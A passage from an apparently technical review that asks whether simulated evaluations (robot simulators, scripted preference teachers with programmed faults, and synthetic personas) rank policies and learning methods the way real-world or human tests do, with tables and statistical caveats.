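The nine agents give mixed evidence on whether movement noise during training helps. With each kind of input, the agent trained with full noise scored 0.11 to 0.15 higher on the real robot than the one trained with half. But the agents trained without noise also beat the half-noise agents, and with colour images the agent without noise did best. The agents without noise had trained with sliding on, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from that of sliding.

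Movement noise could therefore have improved some agents even though it did not improve the simulator's ranking of them. It is also riskier in testing than uniform label flips, which shrink the gaps between policies without changing their order. A small random movement can change which agent scores higher, for example by pushing one into an obstacle while leaving another on course.

The evidence that variation in training helps is clearer. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, trained policies for a two-armed robot on 50 real demonstrations and 50 simulated ones, then tested them in real scenes that were not in the training data. When the simulated demonstrations came from a copy of the original scene, the policies succeeded in 33% of trials. Randomizing the lighting and textures raised this to 48%. Redesigning the simulated rooms and swapping in different objects raised it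 to 55%. Each figure averages three tasks with 20 trials each, so the difference between 48% and 55% could easily be chance, but the improvement from 33% to 55% is less likely to be.

### Averaging over random scenes or matching the real one

Li and colleagues compared randomizing their simulator, SIMPLER, with matching it to the real scene. The randomized mode varies the background, lighting, table texture and number of distracting objects, then averages each policy's success rate over all the variants. The matched mode places a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects, copies real textures onto those objects and adjusts the colour of the robot's arm.

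They tested both modes on six policies for the same kind of robot, including three copies of the RT-1 model saved at different stages of training. A lower MMRV is better.

| Task | MMRV, randomized | MMRV, matched | Pearson, randomized | Pearson, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 0.084 | 0.031 | 0.960 | 0.976 |
| Moving one object near another | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.887 | 0.855 |
| Drawer tasks | 0.235 | 0.027 | 0.486 | 0.942 |
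| Average | 0.143 | 0.056 | 0.778 | 0.924 |

The matched scenes ranked the policies better on average, mainly because of the drawer tasks. On the other tasks the two were close, and the randomized scenes had a slightly higher correlation for moving objects. Both were far better than a common method that uses no simulator and scores a policy by how closely it predicts the movements in recorded demonstrations. That method had an average MMRV of 0.375.

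Someone choosing a policy for either drawer task by its score in the randomized scenes would have picked one much worse than the best. For opening and closing drawers, the policy that scored highest in those scenes succeeded 48% of the time on the real robot, while the best policy succeeded 87% of the time. For opening a drawer and putting an apple inside, the rates were 7% and 41%. In the matched scenes, the best policy scored highest on both tasks. On each of the other two tasks, the same policy scored highest in both kinds of scene. For moving objects, that policy was also the best on the real robot. For picking up a can, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 92% for the best policy.

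Li and colleagues' explanation is that some policies are more sensitive than others to scenes that look unreal, and that the randomized scenes look less like the real ones. A simple model shows why averaging doesn't fix this. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, $s_i$ its sensitivity to unrealistic images, and $g_v$ the visual difference between variant $v$ and reality. If the policy's success rate in that variant is $R_i - s_i g_v$, its average over the variants is

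$$\bar{S}_i = R_i - s_i\,\bar{g}$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average visual difference. Averaging removes the effect of any single odd variant, but $\bar{g}$ stays above zero because every variant looks somewhat unlike the real scene. A worse policy $j$ overtakes a better policy $i$ when $(s_i - s_j)\,\bar{g}$ is larger than $R_i - R_j$.

The results for opening and closing drawers fit this model. The fully trained RT-1 succeeded 87% of the time on the real robot and 32% in the randomized scenes, a loss of 55 points. RT-2-X, which is larger, fell from 48% to 35%, a loss of 13 points. RT-1 lost 42 points more than RT-2-X, slightly more than its 39-point lead on the real robot, so RT-2-X came first in the randomized scenes.

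Averaging works better when the variation also occurs in reality. The real arm's colour appeared to change on camera as the arm moved, so even in the matched mode Li and colleagues averaged over four arm colours tuned to real videos. One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up the can with the simulated arm's original colour, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the tuned colours. Averaging over simulated annotators, like averaging over randomized scenes, does not remove a bias that they all share.

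Matching only part of a scene did not reliably help. In a test with three policies on drawer tasks, the unmatched scenes had an MMRV of 0.087. Adding the real background and the drawer's real texture, but not the arm's colours, raised it to 0.142. Matching all three lowered it to 0.050. Li and colleagues suspect that policies do badly when parts of an image don't fit together. But with only three policies, one swap in the ranking changes the MMRV a lot.

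Some physical errors affected the ranking more than others. For the can task, the team fitted the simulated motors to recordings of the real robot's movements. Replacing those settings with less accurate ones worsened the MMRV from 0.031 to between 0.070 and 0.100. Changing the can's mass and the friction of the gripper and the drawers shifted success rates by up to 15%, but the ranking stayed good. Researchers who only need a ranking can therefore leave some errors uncorrected, as long as they have checked which ones affect the ranking.

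Li and colleagues based these adjustments on images and recorded movements, whereas Kadian and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the best ranking. Li and colleagues' result is therefore less likely to be overfitted to the policies they tested.

Varied scenes still help identify what makes a policy fail. Li and colleagues changed one feature at a time and compared the effects in simulation and reality. On the real robot, new plain table colours reduced success by 4% on average and new patterned textures by 25%. In simulation, the reductions were 2% and 24%.

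### Do realistic failures go with better rankings?

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) examines whether simulators that reproduce such weaknesses also rank policies better. The team ran five vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, on up to nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real robot. They changed the scene's appearance, the object layout, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves, and ranked the policies separately under each type of change.

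To compare patterns of failure, they rescaled each policy's results. If $S_d$ is a policy's success rate under change $d$, its sensitivity to that change is

$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}}$$

The least damaging change scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1, however good the policy is overall. The table gives the average sensitivity of the five policies and how well each simulator's rankings matched the real ones.

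| Setting | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 | | |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested | 0.40 | 0.128 |

New objects hurt policies most on the real robot and in REALM, which also ranked the policies best. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt most. SIMPLER exaggerated the effect of appearance and ranked the policies worst. Its average covers only three types of change, but VLA-Arena and REALM still score higher on those three, averaging 0.60 and 0.70.

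The link between realistic failures and good rankings is plausible, since a simulator that makes the wrong tasks hard will penalize the wrong policies. But the evidence comes from only three simulators, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. The team had also adjusted REALM to move the objects the robot had to handle, because the original version moved only the surrounding ones. General realism could explain both the realistic failures and the good rankings, so copying the pattern of failures alone might not improve a ranking.

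The rankings are also uncertain. The team ran each policy on the real robot five times per task for each type of change. With nine tasks, each real success rate comes from about 45 trials, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time. With five policies to rank, a random order would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time for any one type of change.

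REALM's advantage also disappears if the aim is only to find the best policy. Both REALM and VLA-Arena ranked the policy π0.5 first under all four types of change, and it was the best on the real robot under three of them.

SIMPLER's poor result is surprising because Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 with matched scenes. But the new experiment used a different robot and different policies and tasks, and it ranked the policies under deliberate changes to the task. Li and colleagues' six policies also included a barely trained one that almost any test would put near the bottom, which made the ranking easier, as untuned LLaMA did in AlpacaFarm. A good result for one set of policies and tasks is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will rank another set well.

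The team improved REALM's rankings by fine-tuning the policies on a few simulated demonstrations before testing them in the simulator. The mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and the MMRV halved to 0.015. Some policies became worse at some tasks, so the better rankings did not depend on every policy improving. Fine-tuning probably helped by reducing the effect of unfamiliar simulated images, which had hurt some policies more than others.

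Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the rankings were still reasonable, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than before any fine-tuning. The team suggests that the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks and stopped responding normally to changes such as a reworded instruction. Because it compared these amounts using the same five policies and the same real trials, the 0.875 figure may be somewhat optimistic for new policies.

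### High correlations from reconstructed scenes

Two other projects from 2026 report higher correlations, and both rely on detailed copies of real scenes. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) builds simulated scenes automatically from videos. Across seven tasks, the mean Pearson correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911, and the mean MMRV was 0.018. The team compared five policies on the four easier tasks but only three policies on the three harder ones, and a high correlation is more likely to occur by chance with fewer policies.

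A rival simulator, PolaRiS, had a mean correlation more than 0.59 lower on the same policies. PolaRiS normally relies on lightly fine-tuning policies on its own simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped that step for both simulators. Their scenes work better than PolaRiS without this fine-tuning, but PolaRiS might do much better when used as intended.

Ranawaka and colleagues used random variation mainly for training. They generated versions of each scene with different objects, layouts and tasks. Adding varied objects to the training data raised a policy's real-world success rate with unfamiliar objects by 50 points on a task that involved putting a pot on a stove.

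Lu and colleagues also found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies tested with familiar and new scenes and objects. They calculated it across all combinations of policy and difficulty level, so it is weaker evidence about how well the simulator ranks policies. It can be high simply because the same tests are hard in the simulator and in the real world. The following success rates are invented.

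| Test | Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 80% | 75% |
| Easy | B | 75% | 80% |
| Hard | A | 20% | 15% |
| Hard | B | 15% | 20% |

The simulator ranks the two policies wrongly on both tests, yet the Pearson correlation across the four rows is 0.99. To check whether a simulator ranks policies correctly, researchers need to compare the policies within each test, or average each policy's results over the same tests before ranking.

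### Ranking methods that learn from real data

*H2RBench* is more like AlpacaFarm because it ranks learning methods. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues compared four ways to teach a robot using videos of people and a smaller number of robot demonstrations. Phantom edits the videos to replace the human arm with a robot arm. Point Policy tracks matching points on people, robots and objects. AMPLIFY learns general patterns of motion from the videos, and GHOST learns a series of intermediate goals.

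The team trained each method twice for each of four tasks. For the simulated version, a motion-planning program supplied the robot demonstrations, and the team tested the policy in a reconstruction of the real workspace. For the real version, people supplied the demonstrations by steering a physical arm, and the team tested the policy on that arm. Simulation could therefore introduce errors in both training and testing, as it can when simulated annotators replace people. But both versions used real human videos, so only part of the training data changed.

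Simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.894, a Spearman correlation of 0.851 and an MMRV of 0.06. These figures are encouraging, but they combine all 16 pairs of method and task, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. In simulation, the four methods averaged 65% success at putting a mug on a plate and 56% at stacking bowls, but only 13% at fitting a ring onto a peg and 13% at putting three toys into a box. Much of the correlation probably arises because the same tasks were hard in simulation and in reality.

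GHOST came first on every task in simulation. The order of the other three methods was much less clear, with scores between 57% and 62% on the mug task and between 2% and 8% on the peg task. When methods score this closely, the low MMRV is more informative than the correlations.

Comparing methods also adds a source of error that comparing finished policies does not, because the same method can produce a better or worse policy each time it is trained. Over three training runs in simulation, Point Policy and AMPLIFY both averaged 61% at stacking bowls, with standard deviations of 17 and 10 points, respectively. The team trained only one policy per method and task for the real robot, so chance alone could decide which of the two methods did better there, even if the simulator were perfect.

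## Do scripted teachers that make mistakes predict results with human teachers?

*H2RBench* ranked methods that learn from demonstrations. Robots can also learn from preferences. A person picks the better of two short clips of a simulated robot, and a reward model learns from these choices. Researchers in this field randomized their simulated annotators before language models could act as annotators. They usually replace the person with a scripted teacher, a program that labels clips using a known reward function and sometimes makes programmed mistakes.

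In the experiments that also used human labels, the method that did best with scripted labels usually did best with human labels too. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the winner each time was the researchers' own method. The gaps between methods differed a lot between scripted and human labels, and some methods changed rank. Adding programmed mistakes to the scripted labels also changes the ranking, but there is little evidence that it brings the ranking closer to the one from human labels.

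In nearly all of these experiments, the known reward function also scored the finished policies. Only the training labels changed from scripted to human, so the experiments test whether rankings hold when people label the training data, but not when people judge the finished policies.

### Programmed faults

Early studies used a perfect teacher, which always chose the clip with more reward. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark whose teachers have faults that people might have. If clips A and B each last $H$ steps and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the teacher prefers A with probability

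$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\,\big(r^A_t - r^B_t\big)\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two additions. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the teacher picks the clip with more reward. At $\beta = 0$ the teacher chooses at random, and its errors disappear as $\beta$ grows. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 gives later steps more weight. Separate rules add random mistakes, ties and refusals to answer.

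| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more reward | $\beta \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Stoc | Sometimes picks the worse clip, mostly when the two are close | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | Reverses labels at random | 10% of labels |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skip | Refuses to answer when both clips are poor | Reward below a threshold |
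| Equal | Declares a tie when the clips are similar | Difference below a threshold |

For the Myopic teacher, the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. The thresholds for Skip and Equal are 10% of the current policy's average total reward per clip, so they rise as the policy improves. Each teacher has only one fault, so researchers can measure each fault's effect separately.

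Lee and colleagues compared two algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. PrefPPO applies PPO to a learned reward model. PEBBLE first explores without labels, then rescores all its past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both algorithms learned fairly well from Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc, whose errors are random. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle's perfect labels.

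The team also compared ways of choosing which clips to ask about. Asking about the pairs for which the reward model's predictions were least certain worked best, even when the teacher called more of those pairs ties. A perfect teacher might make methods that pick close pairs look better than they would with people, because it judges those pairs as reliably as easy ones, while a person may see no difference.

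### Different faults, different winners

A later comparison of three algorithms ranked them differently for different teachers. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested PEBBLE and two methods based on it, MRN and RIME. MRN aims to learn from fewer labels. RIME, the team's own method, ignores labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverses those that conflict most. The table gives the average reward on the four-legged walking task.

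| Teacher | PEBBLE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 620 | 683 | 678 |
| Equal | 743 | 667 | 784 |
| Skip | 776 | 653 | 756 |
| Myopic | 623 | 526 | 688 |
| Mistake, averaged over five error rates | 209 | 140 | 416 |

The first four rows average five runs each, and scores often varied by 100 points or more between runs, so MRN's five-point lead in the first row is too small to be meaningful. Still, MRN was first with the perfect teacher and last with the other four. Each teacher also produced the same order of the three algorithms on Hammer, a robot-arm task, which would be a surprising coincidence if the changes in order were only noise.

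Random mistakes also reversed the ranking on a two-legged walking task, where PEBBLE beat MRN by 692 to 537 with the Mistake teacher but lost with each of the other four. The choice of fault can therefore decide which algorithm wins. A faulty teacher should predict human results better than a perfect one only if people have the same fault to a similar degree.

### Tests with human labels

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of reward model, once on scripted labels and once on human ones. The per-step model scores each step of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The LSTM model, a recurrent neural network, takes earlier steps into account. Preference Transformer, the team's own method, also does this and learns how much weight to give each step. The team then used each reward model's scores to train a policy on recorded robot behaviour, with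 the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, IQL, each time.

The scripted teacher made no mistakes. In the table, a score of 100 means expert performance on the maze and walking tasks, and success in every trial on the robot arm tasks.

| Tasks and labels | Per-step | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Mazes, human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping, scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
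| Walking and hopping, human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm, scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm, human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The methods ranked in the same order with scripted and human labels for the mazes and the robot arm. For walking and hopping, the LSTM model was first with scripted labels and Preference Transformer was first with human ones. One of the four walking and hopping datasets caused this change, and without it Preference Transformer leads with both kinds of label. On that dataset, Preference Transformer scored 39 and the LSTM 86 with scripted labels, while Preference Transformer scored 69 and the LSTM 39 with human labels. Scores on this dataset varied by about 30 to 40 points between runs, so chance may have contributed.

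The gaps between methods changed more consistently than their ranking. Averaged over all three groups, Preference Transformer led the LSTM model by 3 points with scripted labels and by 15 with human labels. Preference Transformer's score hardly changed, while the other two methods' scores fell by 9 to 11 points. A researcher who used only the scripted teacher would have found the best method but might have thought the improvement too small to matter.

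Kim and colleagues also checked how often the scripted teacher agreed with people about the same clips, and found a lot of disagreement on every task. In one pair from a maze, the scripted teacher chose a four-legged robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, and the person chose the other robot. The team concluded that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading. The human teachers were the researchers themselves, following written instructions to mark down a fallen robot even if it had got further, so much of the disagreement probably came from a consistent difference in standards rather than carelessness.

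This is also one of the few experiments in which people judged the finished policies. The researchers compared anonymized clips and preferred Preference Transformer's policies to those of both rival methods, which matches its lead in the mazes the clips came from.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared three systems. Their own method, DPPO, trains a policy from preferences without a reward model. The other two use Preference Transformer as the reward model but train the policy with different algorithms, IQL and CQL. These are the scores with human labels:

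| Tasks | DPPO | Preference Transformer with IQL | Preference Transformer with CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 |
| Handling a pen | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
| Kitchen tasks | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 |

With a perfect scripted teacher, DPPO stayed ahead on average and the IQL version performed about as well as it had with human labels, but the CQL version did far worse. The average ranking stayed the same because the CQL version was already last, which was partly luck. With human labels on walking and hopping, it trailed the IQL version by only 5.6 points and beat it on two of the six datasets. A similar drop for a system in the middle of the ranking could easily have changed the order. The two versions use the same type of reward model, so the effect of switching to scripted labels depended on the algorithm that trained the policy.

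An and colleagues left out the mazes because they had found a bug. The recorded data was based on a goal that moved at random between attempts, but the test always used the same goal. When the team fixed this and retested three algorithms that learn from the true reward, IQL went from first on all four mazes to last on two. The maze results in *Preference Transformer* therefore deserve less weight.

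The perfect teachers in these two studies made no mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested a scripted teacher that did, called Mistake, and collected labels from people, though on different tasks. They asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and told them only that it should learn to do backflips. RIME learned much better than PEBBLE from 100 of these labels, as it had on most tasks with the Mistake teacher. But with only two methods, the match could easily be chance.

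Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for backflips. If these were random errors, the formula for uniform flips implies that 100 labels would carry about as much information as four clean ones. RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row. With the scripted teacher, raising the error rate from 10% to 30% without adding labels cut RIME's score on two-legged walking from 909 to 493. The students may therefore have disagreed with the experts partly because they consistently valued something else. Cheng and colleagues expect a method that does well with many scripted teachers to be more likely to do well with real people, but also call for noise models that are closer to human behaviour.

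### Total reward and regret

A scripted teacher usually adds up the reward in a clip. People may instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 as a model of human preferences. This shortfall is the clip's regret. If $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that the robot can still earn from state $s$, and chance plays no part, then

$$\text{Regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

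The bracket contains the reward earned during the clip plus the most the robot can earn afterwards. Regret is zero if the robot does everything right.

Suppose two robots earn one point per metre, and each could cover 50 metres from where it starts. Robot A sprints 6 metres, then falls and can't get up, so its regret is $50 - (6 + 0) = 44$. Robot B walks 4 metres and could still cover another 45, so its regret is $50 - (4 + 45) = 1$. A teacher that adds up reward prefers A, but a person who judges by regret prefers B.

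Random mistakes can't turn the first judgement into the second, because uniform flips below 50% don't change which robot gets most of the labels. In the example, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ and a flip rate of 10% still picks A, the robot that fell, about 80% of the time.

Skipped questions and ties don't reverse the preference either. Short-sightedness can reverse it, because A earns nothing while it lies on the ground at the end of the clip. But a Myopic teacher would still prefer a robot that runs fast and falls at the last step.

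This matters for rankings because many algorithms, including PEBBLE and the per-step model, assume that annotators add up reward. A scripted teacher that does so produces labels that fit this assumption. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that models preferences by regret and accounts for the policy that produced each clip. If people do judge by regret, a teacher that adds up reward would probably understate the advantage of such a method, whether or not the teacher makes random mistakes.

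It is less clear that regret explains the human labels in these experiments. Kim and colleagues suggest that people consider the context of each action and give more weight to striking moments, which would also explain why people mark down a fallen robot. The per-step model performed worse with human labels than with scripted ones, as either explanation predicts. But performance dropped slightly more for the LSTM model, which can use context.

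The difference between regret and reward should also matter less for chatbots. When annotators compare two complete answers to the same request, both answers start from the same point and nothing follows them, so the one with more reward also has less regret. The two rules could still lead to different choices for a single turn in a longer conversation, for example if a pleasing answer makes the rest of the conversation less useful.

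### Crowdsourced labels and noise filters

Most of the human labels so far came from researchers who knew the tasks well. Uni-RLHF, published in 2024, is a platform for collecting feedback that comes with large sets of crowdsourced labels for standard control tasks. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used its labels from 100 annotators to compare four reward models on walking, running and hopping tasks:

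- The per-step model is similar to the one in Kim and colleagues' experiment.
- RIME-offline adapts RIME's noise filter to a fixed set of labels.
- PrefMMT is a transformer that considers the whole clip.
- PrefMoE, the team's own method, combines four versions of part of PrefMMT and learns how much weight to give each of them for a particular clip.

The team then flipped a further 30% of the labels at random.

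| Reward model | Human labels | Human labels with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| RIME-offline | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Per-step | 60.7 | not reported |

PrefMoE came first with and without the flips, but the next two methods swapped places. RIME-offline was 10 points behind PrefMMT with the human labels and 3 points ahead after the flips. The flips added to the annotators' own errors, so the second column shows what can happen when labels are noisier than human labels. AlpacaFarm's pool with flips was noisier than its crowdworkers, so it may also have favoured noise-resistant methods.

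The noise filter lost most of its advantage on robot-arm tasks with labels from ten annotators. RIME-offline averaged 62.5% success on five tasks, compared with 62.7% for the per-step reward model. On two of these tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, RIME had a large lead in the earlier Mistake teacher tests over PEBBLE, which uses a per-step reward model.

| Task | Mistake teacher: RIME | Mistake teacher: PEBBLE | Human labels: RIME-offline | Human labels: per-step |
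|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button | 85.7 | 50.1 | 63.8 | 66.4 |
| Sweeping an object | 52.0 | 19.1 | 44.2 | 46.7 |

The small deficits with human labels are within the variation between runs, but the large leads are gone. The two experiments also differ in other ways, since the original RIME had an extra pre-training step and collected at least 10,000 labels during training on these tasks, while the offline version learned from 2,000 fixed pairs. Yuan and colleagues suspect that, because these human labels contained few random errors to remove, the filter discarded clips that were hard to judge but informative.

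They also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of labelled pairs the same. With 10 annotators, PrefMoE and PrefMMT did about equally well. With 100, PrefMoE was 7 points ahead, so a simulator with a small, uniform pool could miss the difference between them. RIME-offline lost only about 2.5 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped, but it too got worse as the number of annotators grew. Yuan and colleagues say this is because its filter looks for individual wrong labels, whereas people with different preferences disagree systematically.

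## Do varied synthetic personas transfer to real people?

Researchers simulate the systematic disagreement between people with different tastes by writing personas, short descriptions of invented people, and prompting a language model to judge responses as each persona would. A large set of personas adds variety without making any single simulated annotator inconsistent.

Real people have preferred the answers of models trained on synthetic users, which supports policy transfer. There is less evidence for ranking transfer, although the same method won with synthetic and real feedback in most of the few comparisons available. Personas also tend to exaggerate the disagreement between groups of people and leave out most of the disagreement within each group.

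### Each user as an environment

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) explicitly apply domain randomization to preferences. They treat each user as an environment with its own reward function. A model trained on enough simulated users should then be able to adapt to a real one.

Their method, few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), shows the model a few of a user's past choices along with each new request. The model can use these choices to work out what the user likes, much as a robot with memory can work out the weight of a puck. Each training step has four parts:

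1. Pick a simulated user $u$.
2. Draw a few of that user's labelled preference pairs, $D_u$, and put them in the prompt.
3. Draw another pair from the same user, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$.
4. Adjust the model so that it favours $y_c$ over $y_r$ after reading $D_u$.

The main version uses the IPO loss, which pushes the model's preference for the chosen response towards a fixed target:

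$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big], \qquad h_\theta = \log\frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x, D_u)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c \mid x, D_u)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x, D_u)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r \mid x, D_u)}$$

The average covers users as well as pairs, so the model does well only if it adapts to each user. In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the user based on the example choices, then answers with that description in its context.

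### More variation between users, less within each

For their broadest task, general question answering, Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, location and gender. GPT-4o wrote the questions, including some that anyone might ask and others suited to people with a particular trait, such as a question about retirement.

Personas can disagree only if the responses differ, and random sampling did little to vary them. When a small model answered the same question ten times, the answers had an average similarity of 0.96 at a temperature of 0.3 and 0.94 at 1.0. Asking the model to list several viewpoints on the question and answer from each lowered the similarity to 0.78, and also using several models lowered it to 0.71.

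The next steps made each persona more consistent. A short description leaves many choices open, so the same persona might prefer a vegan recipe in one pair and a steakhouse in another. GPT-4o went through a set of pairs for each persona. When the description did not settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description that would lead to the same choice next time. It then relabelled all the pairs using the finished description. The team also had every pair labelled with the responses in both orders and discarded pairs where the label depended on the order.

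To check the result, they repeatedly sampled labels from the same persona for the same pair and calculated their entropy, which is 0 if the labels always agree and 0.69 nats if they split evenly. Refining the personas cut the entropy from 0.64 to 0.13. If all pairs were equally uncertain, the less common label would have gone from about 34% of labels to 3%.

AlpacaFarm's flips, by contrast, make each annotator less consistent without distinguishing one annotator from another. Singh and colleagues also use chance, but they randomly choose the answer to each open question about a persona's taste only once and then keep it fixed, just as friction stays fixed within a single run of a robot simulator. Flips would also make it harder for FSPO to identify a user. Eight reliable labels can carry up to 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 kinds of user. If 25% of the labels are flipped at random, they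 carry at most about 1.5 bits.

The team also limited how much simulated users could disagree, and regenerated data when they disagreed too much. Some overlap between users helps the model apply what it learned from one user to another. But a level of disagreement chosen to help training may not match the level among real people.

Singh and colleagues call both variety and consistency crucial for transfer to real users. However, they measured how their steps for achieving these qualities affected the data, and did not compare policies trained with and without those steps. Their experiment therefore shows that a policy trained on such data can transfer, but not that randomization is the reason.

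### Results with simulated users and with people

All the methods started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small model. In simulation, GPT-4o judged the answers with access to the persona's description. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model at general question answering.

| Method | Win-rate with simulated users |
|---|---|
| Starting model prompted with the true persona | 90.9 |
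| FSPO with a written user description | 90.3 |
| FSPO with the IPO loss | 82.6 |
| FSPO with the DPO loss | 81.3 |
| IPO, with one policy for all users | 72.4 |
| VPL, which infers a hidden variable for each user | 67.3 |
| Example choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred responses, with example choices | 62.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context, a method for balancing several objectives | 53.3 |
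| Starting model | 50.0 |

FSPO also came first on two other tasks, explaining things at the right level and writing reviews in a user's style. The order of the two simpler methods varied:

| Task | Example choices, no training | Fine-tuning | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, five education levels | 92.4 | 91.2 | 97.8 |
| Explanations, 550 varied users | 81.4 | 82.9 | 91.8 |
| Reviews, familiar users | 69.1 | 65.6 | 80.4 |
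| Reviews, new combinations of tastes | 59.1 | 70.7 | 73.6 |

For the human study, the team recruited 50 people, evenly split by gender and continent. Each person labelled some preference pairs, which FSPO used as examples, and then chose between two answers to each of 11 new questions. FSPO won 68% of comparisons with the starting model and 72% with a fine-tuned model. The team matched the answers in length, formatting and number of suggestions. This prevented FSPO from winning with longer answers, but it also removed some features on which people and simulated judges might disagree.

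This is good evidence that the policy transferred, because it had learned only from invented users. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, where FSPO had beaten the starting model 83% of the time. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports similar success with a method that learned general features of taste from synthetic preferences, then adapted to each of 28 volunteers using 15 of their choices. The volunteers preferred its personalized answers to GPT-4o's in 67% of comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

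Singh and colleagues' human study provides much less evidence about whether rankings transfer. It places FSPO above two other models, which would happen a third of the time if the order were random. It doesn't show how the other methods rank against one another, or whether any of them would beat FSPO.

The most important comparison missing from the human study is between FSPO and IPO, FSPO's closest rival in simulation. IPO gained 22 points over the starting model without adapting to individual users, about two-thirds of FSPO's 33-point gain. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of FSPO's success with people came from personalization.

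The fine-tuned model and the starting model might also change places when real people judge them. FSPO won 72% of comparisons with the fine-tuned model and 68% with the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this implies that the fine-tuned model would win only about 45% of comparisons with the starting model, whereas a fine-tuned model won 63% in simulation. But the difference between FSPO's two win rates is small, and the two tests may not have used the same fine-tuned model.

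On PRISM, a dataset of choices by real people, FSPO correctly predicted 82.8% of held-out choices and IPO 61.7%. This matches their order in simulation, but the test measured how well the models predict people's choices, and people did not judge the models' own answers.

### Comparing more than two methods

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban et al., 2025) reports a small but direct test of ranking transfer. The paper's method, UserAlign, asks a user to compare pairs of responses and uses the answers to pick the best response from a fixed pool. The baselines are IIDBest, which asks about random pairs, and a random pick. The test involves no policy training, but both the feedback source and the judge change from simulated to human.

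Each simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, given a persona and run at temperature 0. The team then recruited 960 people, half of whom played a persona while the rest followed their own taste. The table shows how often people preferred each method's final choice to a default response.

| Task and instructions | Random | IIDBest | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, playing a persona | 44.2 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
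| Food advice, own taste | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images, playing a persona | 46.9 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Images, own taste | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

The methods ranked in the same order as in simulation every time. But the random pick was almost certain to come last, so only the comparison between UserAlign and IIDBest was a real test. When people chose images by their own taste, UserAlign's 3-point lead was within the uncertainty. UserAlign's average lead, including results after fewer questions, was 9 points when people played a persona and 5 when they did not. This difference could be chance, but it would be expected if people are more consistent when following a written description, because UserAlign assumes that users never contradict themselves.

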